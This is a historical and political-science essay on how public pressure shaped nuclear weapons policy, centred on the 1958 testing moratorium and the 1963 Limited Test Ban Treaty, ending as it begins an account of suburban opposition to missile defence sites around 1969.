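# Public pressure and national leaders' policy on nuclear weapons and AI risk

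## How public pressure can reach a security decision, and how its influence is judged

Citizens have been trying to change what governments do with nuclear weapons since 1945. Since 2023, a smaller set of campaigns has tried to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Governments treat both as matters of national security. Public pressure means any action by citizens outside government meant to change a leader's decision, including protests, petitions, lobbying, referendums and votes. Nuclear examples include a campaign against bomb tests after 1954 and suburban revolts against missile defence sites around 1970. In the 1980s there were huge demonstrations against new missiles in Western Europe, and the American freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same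 time. Some of these campaigns came before large changes in policy, but historians, political scientists and retired officials still disagree about whether they caused the changes.

Security policy is harder for people outside government to influence than most domestic policy. On schools or taxes, a citizen can work on a mayor, a governor, a court or a legislature. But the sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that state and local officials have no control over nuclear weapons policy, and that judges and even members of Congress have mostly indirect influence, such as making an issue more visible or encouraging reformers inside the executive branch. A president and a small circle of advisers decide, often using secret information, and there is a long tradition of thinking that this is how it should be. Realists, who treat conflict between states as the natural condition,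 hold that diplomacy needs secrecy and flexibility and that a strong public voice would damage both. Liberals think that accountability to voters restrains leaders from war. Ole Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, traces this debate back to Kant and Bentham.

### The channels

Elections are the most obvious way for the public to influence security policy, but Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues (2006), in *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, list three conditions for this: voters must have coherent views on foreign policy, those views must come to mind when they vote, and the candidates must differ. In 1968 Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey sounded so alike on Vietnam that voters had little basis for choosing between them. In 1972 George McGovern promised to bring the troops home within six months, and the war influenced the vote more than any other issue did. McGovern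 lost, a reminder that votes can work against military restraint as well as for it. Acton (2010), in *The Role of the Public*, expected that any government facing competing parties would be accused of weakness if it took the last steps towards eliminating its nuclear arsenal.

Legislatures matter mainly because they control money. When Ronald Reagan began his military build-up in 1981, opinion in the districts of members of Congress strongly influenced their votes on Pentagon spending, according to a study by Larry Bartels that Holsti reviews. Here too, the pressure was for more weapons.

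Alliances give citizens of one country some influence over another country's weapons. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) recalls his earlier research on how protest in Western Europe helped bring about the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles.

Public pressure can also work more quietly, through sympathetic officials. Knopf describes groups that tacitly support officials who already lean their way and need help in internal arguments. During the Cold War, some Western groups also built relationships with key figures in the Soviet Union. The effect can outlast the campaign. The United States set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 in response to a range of political pressures, and Meyer regards it as a permanent staff whose job was to keep arms control on the government's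 internal agenda.

Reputation and norms work by making a policy shameful. The campaigns to ban landmines and cluster munitions relied mostly on this. For nuclear weapons the relevant norm is the nuclear taboo, the widely shared view that no state should use them first.

Culture changes what the people around leaders talk about, though it reaches leaders themselves slowly, if at all. Meyer cites the films *On the Beach* (1959), *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and *The Day After* (1983), each of which set off public discussion of nuclear war. He doubts that *Oppenheimer* (2023) will do as much. Knopf suggests, in what he labels speculation, that protest may also help leaders learn what nuclear weapons do, because a protest wave that forces meetings and briefing papers makes leaders spend time on the subject.

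These routes work better at some stages of a decision than at others. Knopf concluded from case studies of American arms control that protest could put arms talks, and sometimes a particular proposal, on the agenda, but had little influence over the details once serious negotiation began. Civil society groups mattered again at ratification, when a president needed votes in the Senate. In his statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), he also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. That finding covers only the decision to seek talks, so a movement could succeed by this measure and still dislike all the terms that were negotiated.

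### What people think, and how much it counts

Opinion is the side people take on an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or act. Salience is often more important to a politician. In the 2004 American election, for example, about a third of voters named foreign policy as the most important factor in their choice, and among them views on the Iraq war affected the vote more than views on the economy or social issues. Aldrich and colleagues report that other voters' opinions about Iraq had little effect on how they voted.

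Public attention does not track danger either. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' "Doomsday Clock", a rough public signal of nuclear risk, stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 90 seconds when Meyer wrote. At that time, an anti-nuclear march in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew a couple of dozen people, as far as he could tell from photographs.

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which opinion can turn into policy, responsiveness and selection. Under responsiveness, a serving leader changes position because of what the public wants. Under selection, voters elect someone who already holds the position they want. A movement that hopes for responsiveness should therefore press whoever is in office now, while one that relies on selection needs a suitable candidate and has to wait for an election.

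Responsiveness can also happen before anyone protests. The political scientist V. O. Key compared public opinion to a system of dikes, and James Rosenau compared it to a sleeping giant: leaders do as they like within limits, and they stay within the limits because crossing them would be costly. This makes influence hard to see, since the policy that a leader quietly dropped leaves no march behind it. It also means that leaders act on what they *believe* the public thinks, which may be wrong. Steven Kull and I. M. Destler found that many members of Congress distrusted polls and judged opinion from vocal constituents and the media, while administration officials judged it from Congress. An organised minority has an obvious advantage in a system like that. (What officials do when somebody hands them actual poll results is a separate question, and experimenters have tested it directly.)

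### Who leads whom

For about twenty years after the Second World War, most American scholars would have seen little point in asking whether public pressure affects security policy. Holsti divides the consensus named after the political scientist Gabriel Almond and the columnist Walter Lippmann into three claims: mass opinion on foreign affairs is volatile, it has no coherent structure, and it has little effect on policy. Almond relied heavily on a Gallup question about the country's most important problem, on which foreign affairs rose only after a war or crisis had begun. Philip Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers two and four years later so poorly that he called them "non-attitudes". A State Department official expressed the third claim when he told a researcher, "To hell with public opinion". Lippmann's own view fits that claim badly, because he complained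 in 1955 that the public had too much influence and had imposed a veto on officials who knew better. If the consensus was right, protest should rise and fall with the headlines and have little effect on policy.

The claim that public opinion is volatile has held up worst. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro went through more than 6,000 survey questions and found 425 on foreign policy that pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and 1982. Opinion moved by no more than 6 percentage points on 51 per cent of these questions, and by less than 10 on another 22 per cent. The larger shifts mostly followed wars, confrontations and other events that could reasonably change people's minds. John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell in proportion to the logarithm of casualties, so early deaths reduced support far more than the same number of later ones. The public was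 still not well informed, as Holsti stresses. People seem to apply a few general beliefs, such as those about the use of force, to each new issue.

Findings about the effect of public opinion are harder to interpret. Alan Monroe compared policy outcomes with public preferences in 222 cases between 1960 and 1974, and found that they matched in 92 per cent of the foreign policy cases. Page and Shapiro used a stricter test, comparing *changes* in opinion with later changes in policy, and found a match of 62 per cent on foreign policy. Neither figure shows that opinion caused the policy, because leaders may have persuaded the public first. Monroe himself offered manipulation by elites as one explanation of his very high figure. Thomas Graham's 1989 study deserves more weight because he checked the correlations against primary documents. He examined four arms control cases from Truman to Reagan,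 using over 500 opinion surveys, and concluded that opinion affected decisions at every stage, including negotiation. The effect varied with the size of the majority, which he grouped into bands of 50 to 59 per cent, 60 to 69, 70 to 79, and 80 or above. His conclusion seems to conflict with Knopf's finding that negotiators were fairly insulated, but Graham measured the state of opinion, while Knopf measured the presence of protest.

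In elite-cue theory, influence runs the other way. Public opinion about foreign affairs largely follows elite cues, which are signals from politicians or experts. In *Assuming the costs of war* (2007), Adam Berinsky compared surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq war and found little sign that citizens weighed costs against benefits. The pattern of conflict among politicians explained their views better. Eric Larson similarly argued that public support for a mission survives heavy casualties when leaders agree on it, but that even a few deaths erode support when leaders are divided. If this is right, public opposition to a weapon or a technology should appear after prominent politicians split over it, and a campaign without prominent political allies should fail.

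That seems too strong as a general rule. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes work by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, who reply that the public may lack information but has principles, and that people take cues from one another as well as from Washington. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) argues that most survey experiments test a single issue and so hide how much the effect of elite cues varies between issues. A result about casualties in Iraq therefore may not carry over to missile treaties or to AI.

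The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that whoever is losing a political fight has a reason to bring in more people. Meyer bases his account of the anti-nuclear movements on this idea. Most of the time, he argues, experts disagree about nuclear weapons but each faction trusts that officials will hear its views and that nobody will make a gross mistake. A new weapon such as the hydrogen bomb, a newly recognised danger such as radioactive fallout, or a collapse in arms talks can break that trust. Experts on the losing side then turn to the public, and Meyer thinks they do so more from desperation than from faith in democracy. Clergy, teachers, film-makers and ambitious politicians join in. Scholars use the term political opportunity for features of the political situation, such as a split among policymakers, that make a movement more likely to grow or succeed. Meyer thinks these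 features explain more of the rise and fall of protest than activists' tactics do.

Meyer also explains a movement's decline by what the government does. A movement gathers around a demand short enough to fit on a placard, and when officials reopen talks or soften their language, the demand seems less urgent, although the problem remains. Meyer objects that Anthony Downs's earlier account of a cycle, in which the public discovers a problem, gets excited and grows bored, leaves out the government. If Downs is right, boredom should set in whatever the government does, whereas Meyer would expect protest to fall away after a concession.

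Co-optation happens when a government adopts part of a movement's language or demand in a way that reduces the pressure on it. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the superpowers moved them underground and the number of tests went up. Meyer concludes that arms control has partly protected the arms race from its opponents. The term is easy to misuse, because any partial concession looks like co-optation to someone who wanted the whole demand, and motives are hard to prove. An observer can, however, check whether the protest shrank and whether the underlying programme carried on.

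### Wittner's thesis and its critics

The historian Lawrence Wittner's *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) makes the largest claim in this literature, that a worldwide grassroots campaign challenged the great powers' nuclear priorities and ultimately thwarted their ambitions. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a public discussion of the book, also titled *Confronting the Bomb*, Wittner argues that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit, reduce or give up nuclear weapons over sixty years. He identifies three waves of activism, in the mid to late 1940s, around 1960 and around 1980, and matches each to a burst of government action. He also draws on government archives, memoirs and interviews with officials, so his argument does not rest on the matching dates alone.

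Wittner argues that governments went back to seeking peace through strength once public concern collapsed after the Cold War. The Senate rejected a comprehensive test ban, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty limiting missile defences. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition* reports this argument along with objections from James Goodby, an American ambassador. Goodby agreed that public pressure had an impact, but thought that Wittner neglected career diplomats and treated presidents, above all Reagan, as if they took office without opinions of their own.

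Other practitioners had similar doubts. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement daily. But he said that influence ran both ways, because officials were trying to win over the same public and had wide freedom to act. David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's documentary history, saw the movement as one of several important factors. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was more favourable, but he too found that the movement did best when powerful political figures supported it.

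Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, goes much further in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), calling the claims of Wittner and Knopf significant overstatements. He attributes arms reductions to security conditions, arguing that they became possible after tension between the superpowers eased. He adds that American arms control succeeded more often when presidents resisted the protesters and put deterrence first. Wittner credits public pressure with Harry Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic technology under international control. Ford replies that the plan came before the movement had any real influence.

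Ford has the stronger case on that last point, at least if "movement" means mass protest. The atomic scientists were already lobbying in 1945 and 1946, but they were insiders with access. His wider case is weaker. If protest moves a president to open talks and the president then bargains hard, Knopf's finding about agendas and Ford's about bargaining can both be true. Ford's other main complaint, that protest weakens democracies while leaving dictatorships untouched, requires protest to have influence, and he grants that a public campaign (with Soviet encouragement) persuaded Jimmy Carter to cancel the neutron bomb. Ford's real disagreement is with Meyer, about the end of the Cold War. Meyer thinks that the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control and that this gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to reform. If so, protest helped cause the conditions that Ford treats as the explanation.

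### Judging a case

Arguments like these persist because the evidence is poor. Political leaders rarely credit protesters, least of all on security, and prefer to claim a change as their own achievement, so memoirs and interviews tend to understate a movement's influence. Documents are also ambiguous. Holsti notes that if a file doesn't mention public opinion, officials may have ignored it or may have considered it so habitually that nobody needed to write it down, and that frequent mentions may only show that officials wanted to be on record as having cared. Transcripts occasionally help, though most cases have no evidence as good as the transcript from 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy appeared ready that day to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, largely because he would have struggled to explain a refusal to the public.

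Movements also ask for far more than they get, so Meyer proposes looking for change in the general direction of the demand. If analysts judged the campaign to "ban the bomb" only by whether governments banned the bomb, they would call it a failure and overlook the treaty. Meyer would look for change in official doctrine, the weapons that a government develops or chooses not to develop, military spending, arms control, presidential rhetoric and culture. For example, the United States built fewer B-1 bombers and MX missiles than planners had proposed, and built them more slowly. He also includes signs of strength in the movement itself, such as the number of events and groups and whether officials grant activists access, and he wants analysts to count backlash too.

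Judging a movement by its effects in all these places is fairer than asking only whether it achieved the demand in its slogan, but almost any movement can then show a gain somewhere. To guard against this, Meyer counts only changes that are hard to explain without the protest, so the result depends on how seriously one takes the other explanations. Protest and policy also affect each other. A military build-up provokes protest, protest changes what politicians say, and what they say alters the next round of protest.

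The same four-part test can be used to judge public influence in nuclear and AI cases. The first part is to identify what the public asked for, as distinct from what the most radical wing wanted or what supporters later claimed. The second is to find a route by which that demand could have reached the person who decided. The third is to compare the leader's position before and after the pressure, because a leader who already favoured the policy was not responding to it. The fourth is to consider other explanations, including the adversary's behaviour, cost, technical failure and the leader's own convictions. A case is strong when a leader moved away from a recorded preference after the pressure arrived, and when these other factors gave reason to expect a different decision.

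Reagan's withdrawal of the Marines from Lebanon in February 1984 shows how public pressure can reach a security decision outside the nuclear field. There were calls to bring them home after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen the previous October. Philip Powlick interviewed the policymakers and found that officials read the mood of Congress as public opinion, and that several of them recommended withdrawal on that basis. Public opinion moved mid-level officials and a few senior ones, such as the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, but had little impact on Reagan or his secretary of state, George Shultz. Powlick concluded that events abroad influenced the president more, and that public opinion helped mainly by ensuring that most officials and members of Congress would welcome the decision once he made it.

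## The campaign against nuclear testing and the treaty of 1963

The second of Wittner's three waves of protest began with a weapons test that went wrong. On 1 March 1954 (28 February by Greenwich time), the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons, but it reached 15, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive debris, or fallout, spread for hundreds of miles and fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the men died, and radiation was certainly a factor, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. By May, military analysts had calculated that a bomb of this size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

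Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. Rain washed it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk and stored the strontium in their bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. Yet Burr and Montford note that the commission's own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in the food supply.

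In 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner and the physician Louise Reiss, set out to measure how much strontium-90 from fallout children were absorbing. They asked parents to send in baby teeth and eventually collected about 300,000. Reiss's first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed more strontium-90 in the teeth of children born later in the 1950s than in those of children born at the start of the decade. Later work found about fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. The survey measured exposure, not illness, so it couldn't show how many people fallout would harm. It also gave thousands of families a small part in the research and a reason to follow the test-ban talks in Geneva.

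Organised opposition emerged a few years after the alarm began. The magazine editor Norman Cousins and other critics of testing founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, in 1957. Its startling advertisements helped it grow to about 25,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a test ban treaty signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, including 2,875 Americans. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) started the same year and went further, demanding that Britain give up its own bomb. Its marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people, according to Wittner (2013) in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In November 1961 Women Strike for Peace held a one-day protest that its organisers believed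 had drawn 50,000 women in 60 American cities.

Apart from the turnout at CND's marches, these numbers are not large. SANE's entire membership would have made little difference to a presidential election. But the campaign had the support of some of the best-known American scientists, while government scientists disagreed about whether the tests were necessary. Meyer thinks this kind of split among experts gives a movement an opportunity to influence policy.

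### Eisenhower, Dulles and the moratorium

Dwight Eisenhower worried about world opinion before most of these organisations existed. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954, two months after the Bravo test. He asked whether accepting a moratorium, a temporary halt to tests, would put pressure on the Russians, but he did nothing about it for four years. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials insisted that the United States needed tests to keep its lead in weapons technology, and Eisenhower didn't want to overrule them. Voters didn't force him to, either. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, campaigned for a test ban and lost heavily.

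Eisenhower was still wavering over a test ban in 1957. When government weapons scientists pressed him to continue testing, Wittner quotes him as replying that the United States faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation" and could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". But the scientists had also raised the prospect of "clean" bombs with very little fallout, and at a news conference in June he predicted an "absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was sceptical. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, from Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the weapons scientists, cites a note in which Dulles urged Eisenhower not to reverse his position on a test ban.

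The argument became urgent in March 1958, when American intelligence expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt to testing within days. Dulles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that he wanted Eisenhower to act first by announcing a two-year halt, to begin after Hardtack, the coming series of tests in the Pacific. He thought a Soviet announcement would put the United States in an awkward position before world opinion. Strauss, the deputy defence secretary Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, all opposed him. Dulles was particularly impressed by Twining's objection that allies might think the Americans had become frightened, and the group dropped the idea. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, a note by Eisenhower's staff secretary, records that Strauss telephoned the next day to say that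 Dulles now agreed with him. In public the administration continued to emphasise the cleaner bomb. Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference* of 26 March, invited the United Nations to send scientists to the Pacific to see what progress American scientists had made in reducing fallout.

Khrushchev's halt came at the end of the month, and Dulles went back to his original view. On 26 April he met a panel of senior advisers on disarmament, and he later enclosed the record in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958). He told them that unless the United States did something in the next few months to show that it favoured reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom over the next few years. He asked whether better warheads were worth the country's "moral isolation". To illustrate popular feeling in Germany, he cited the West German chancellor,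 Konrad Adenauer, who wanted disarmament to be the only item on a summit agenda. Adenauer would not insist on adding German reunification, for fear that critics would accuse him of using it to evade disarmament.

Several people in the room disagreed. Strauss called testing "a false issue" because he thought the danger lay in nuclear war, and he doubted that a halt would win much goodwill abroad. The banker and former defence secretary Robert Lovett expected the Soviet Union to refuse adequate inspection, and thought world opinion would then blame the Americans for being difficult. He and John McCloy, another veteran of government, nevertheless came to support an announcement. They thought that if the United States acted alone, it would give the public something it wanted and reduce the pressure for a summit, which they hoped to avoid.

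In a report that Strauss gave Dulles in May, even the Atomic Energy Commission's own advisory committee warned of an approaching crisis over continued testing because of "widespread uneasiness", which it considered often exaggerated. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), Strauss then suggested announcing that the United States would in future test only in ways that produced no fallout. He was the government's strongest defender of testing, and five years before the treaty he had seen that it might be possible to address the public's complaint without ending the tests.

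In July, Eisenhower told Dulles he was inclined to have the commission add to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Pentagon really needed, because "we shall have to take a political decision soon". Dulles's assistant, Greene (1958), recorded this in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*. On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and that talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries hurried through extra tests in September and October and then stopped.

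The moratorium is good evidence that leaders responded to public pressure, mainly because neither man thought the public was right. Eisenhower complained that spring that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* reports that both men thought the real danger was weapons, not tests, but that public opinion demanded a halt. They seem unlikely to have stopped testing without that pressure.

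There are other explanations. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, and that inspectors and monitoring stations could police a ban. In August, a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all significant tests. Without this advice Eisenhower would have had few arguments against Strauss and the generals. He also had his own reason, telling Strauss on 20 August that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The Soviet halt mattered as well, but it put pressure on Washington only because so many people elsewhere already disliked the tests.

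Most of those people were not American voters. Dulles once conceded that resisting the pressure for arms limitation would cost the government "the support of a large part of our own people", but in the records of 1958 he repeatedly mentions Japan, West Germany and Britain. Allied leaders passed public pressure on to Washington because they had to answer to their own voters. In 1959, with a British election approaching and public concern about fallout growing, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan pushed Eisenhower towards a treaty.

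### Back to testing

The Geneva talks stuck on verification. Explosions in the air are easy to detect, but small underground ones look much like earthquakes on a seismograph, and the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. New American data at the end of 1958 seemed to show that the experts had badly underestimated the problem. (The data were wrong, because the Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, but the work was so secret that the error took years to come out.)

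John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed in January 1959 to ban atmospheric tests and continue testing underground. Dulles told him this was politically impossible, because he thought the Soviet Union would use it as a reason to walk out of the talks and the United States would get all the blame. By April the administration had changed its mind, and Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests, with more to follow once the technical problems were solved. Khrushchev rejected the offer and held out for a ban on all tests. The two sides came closer in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the incident wrecked the summit at which they might have reached an agreement.

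Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his military. The following month, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, according to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomats. John F. Kennedy, who had taken office that January, resumed underground tests within weeks of the moratorium's end but held back from atmospheric tests for nearly eight months. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had warned him of a "serious political reaction" to any resumption, and Wittner treats the delay as a sign of the movement's strength.

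The delay was short, though. Women Strike for Peace held its first protest during those months, and in early 1962 students staged the largest disarmament vigil the White House had yet seen. Kennedy still went ahead with atmospheric tests in April. The United States and the Soviet Union together exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Public opinion had helped keep the United States from testing while the Soviet Union also refrained, but once the Soviet Union resumed, it could affect only when and how the United States tested.

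### Kennedy's treaty

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy began using the movement as a diplomatic channel. In November 1962 he met Cousins, by then co-chair of SANE, and asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the president sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders. According to Wittner, he also convinced Kennedy in the spring of 1963 to make a speech that broke with past hostility towards the Soviet Union, and wrote part of it. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University in Washington that June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

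By then a ban on all testing was out of reach. American officials had first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and had come down to between 8 and 10. Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5. Khrushchev would go no higher than 3, and he regarded inspectors as spies. The negotiators who met in Moscow in July therefore took up the limited ban that the United States had first proposed in 1959, and finished in under two weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

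### The fight for the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Kennedy wasn't confident of getting them. The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known scientific advocate of testing, was campaigning against the treaty along with the Republican right. The Joint Chiefs had argued as late as April that the United States could stay ahead only through energetic testing "in all environments". If they testified against the treaty, the Senate would probably reject it.

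Cousins brought a group of organisers to the White House on 7 August. By his later account, letters to Congress were running at about fifteen to one against the treaty, and Kennedy thought that an immediate vote would fail. They agreed to run a national campaign as the Citizens' Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, using advertisements, speakers and letters. Kennedy took a close interest in whom it should recruit, and wanted business leaders and other respectable names alongside the peace groups. Over the same weeks, public approval of the treaty in Harris polls rose from about half to about 80 per cent.

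The letters were not a fair sample of public opinion. About half the public already approved of the treaty in July, but almost all the letters opposed it, because opponents cared enough to write and supporters mostly assumed the matter was settled. The committee's job was less to change minds than to get supporters to speak up. It is unclear how much of the rise in the polls was due to the committee. Kennedy was promoting the treaty hard and the Joint Chiefs came out in favour of it, so the public was also hearing strong support from its leaders.

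The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Burr and Montford credit the treaty's wide public approval to both years of activism and the White House. But Kennedy had also won the Joint Chiefs' support by accepting their conditions on continued nuclear testing and better monitoring of Soviet tests. Without that support, the letters might not have been enough.

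Kennedy sought this pressure himself. His government had signed the treaty before the committee began work, so the campaign of August and September can't explain why he wanted the treaty. He used public pressure to influence senators, which fits Knopf's finding about ratification. But he could hardly have organised such a campaign in seven weeks without the groups and public awareness of fallout that Cousins and his colleagues had spent six years building.

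### What else could explain the treaty

Several Kennedy administration officials gave the movement a great deal of credit for the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, attributed it to "persistent pressure" from influential leaders and movements around the world. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that world opinion was primarily responsible. Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, named SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling as the main forces pushing Kennedy towards it. Wittner relies on all three statements, and they deserve some weight because officials rarely admit to being influenced in this way. But the three men were also defending a treaty they had helped to make, and crediting world opinion helped them present it as having broad public support.

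The Cuban missile crisis is the most familiar alternative explanation for the treaty. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962, and both governments took more interest in a test ban afterwards. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban outright until late spring 1963, so fear from the crisis alone did not produce the agreement. The crisis also revived public fear of nuclear war, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of public pressure.

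Worry about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, probably mattered more to Kennedy himself. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". China troubled him most. He instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev didn't respond. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* trace the concern about proliferation through internal American discussions from the 1950s onwards, so it wasn't invented afterwards to justify the treaty. Kennedy might well have wanted a test ban even without the protests.

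Kennedy would have wanted a ban on all tests, however. A country trying to build its first bomb could test it underground, at greater expense, so some of his advisers doubted that the limited treaty would stop anyone, though they "believed it was worth a try". Proliferation therefore explains why Kennedy cared about testing better than it explains a treaty that covered only the tests that produced fallout. The treaty was limited partly because nobody needed inspectors to detect an explosion in the air. Confidence in underground testing also helped, since the weapons laboratories could continue their work and the Joint Chiefs could accept the result. But these considerations explain only why a limited ban was easy to accept. The American government offered one, starting in 1959, because it was under pressure to offer something.

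Soviet interests best explain why the treaty came in 1963. The United States had proposed versions of the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but until 1963 Khrushchev had refused. His quarrel with China had become bitter, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the one government refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". Khrushchev also feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. He did not want to let inspectors in because, as he wrote in his memoirs, they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Western protesters had little direct influence on these concerns. Even so, Harriman was assuming that people around the world felt strongly about testing, because otherwise refusing to sign would not have hurt China.

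Public pressure thus deserves more credit for the moratorium of 1958 than for the treaty of 1963. In 1958 it led two reluctant men to accept a halt in testing. By 1963 its main effects were that the United States had been offering a ban on atmospheric tests for four years, and that a president who wanted a treaty could get one through the Senate.

### Underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign the treaty, which they saw as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific. Even so, most of the fallout stopped. In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. On that basis, Burr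 and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success.

The treaty did much less to control arms. By the usual counts, the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. In both cases about two-thirds came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The two countries never again tested as often as they had in 1962, but in most years they tested more often than in the mid-1950s. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons because it made underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, agrees that it did little to limit the arms race, but he thinks it slowed proliferation by making tests much more expensive.

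Critics who call the treaty a health measure that protected the arms race have a point about the politics as well as the numbers. Fallout had given the campaign its reach, because people who had no opinion about deterrence still worried about fallout in milk. Underground tests left no fallout in children's teeth, so a treaty that allowed only those tests removed most people's reason to object, even though SANE and Pauling had wanted all tests to end. The movement faded after 1963, when many activists felt that they had won, and many of the rest soon turned to opposing the war in Vietnam. The Soviet Union did not begin another long halt in testing until 1985.

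The treaty looks like co-optation by both available checks, because the protest shrank and the weapons programme continued. It is less clear that anyone intended this. Strauss had wanted to eliminate the fallout so that testing could continue, and McCone had proposed much the same in 1959. But Kennedy had sought a comprehensive ban and repeatedly lowered the number of inspections he would accept to get one. He settled for the limited treaty after that failed, and the generals then made continued testing a condition of their support.

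## Suburban opposition to missile defence sites, 1968 to 1972

After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved American nuclear tests underground, most people in the United States could ignore nuclear weapons again. Then, in November 1967, the Army named the first ten areas where it would look for land for a new missile defence system, and eight were near large cities. In March 1969, President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, largely because people in the suburbs didn't want them.

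The weapon was an anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, an interceptor designed to destroy incoming nuclear warheads by exploding its own nuclear warhead near them. *Amendments to FY 1970 Defense Budget* (Packard, 1969), an options paper that the Pentagon sent to the White House, describes the system. A large radar would detect missiles up to 2,000 miles away. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would then climb above the atmosphere and explode with a force of several megatons, destroying warheads up to 30 miles away. Decoys could confuse Spartan, but they would burn up or separate from the real warhead as they entered the atmosphere. A second interceptor, Sprint, would then attack. It carried a warhead of a few kilotons and flew 50 miles in about 50 seconds. With so little time, Sprint had to be in or near the place it protected.

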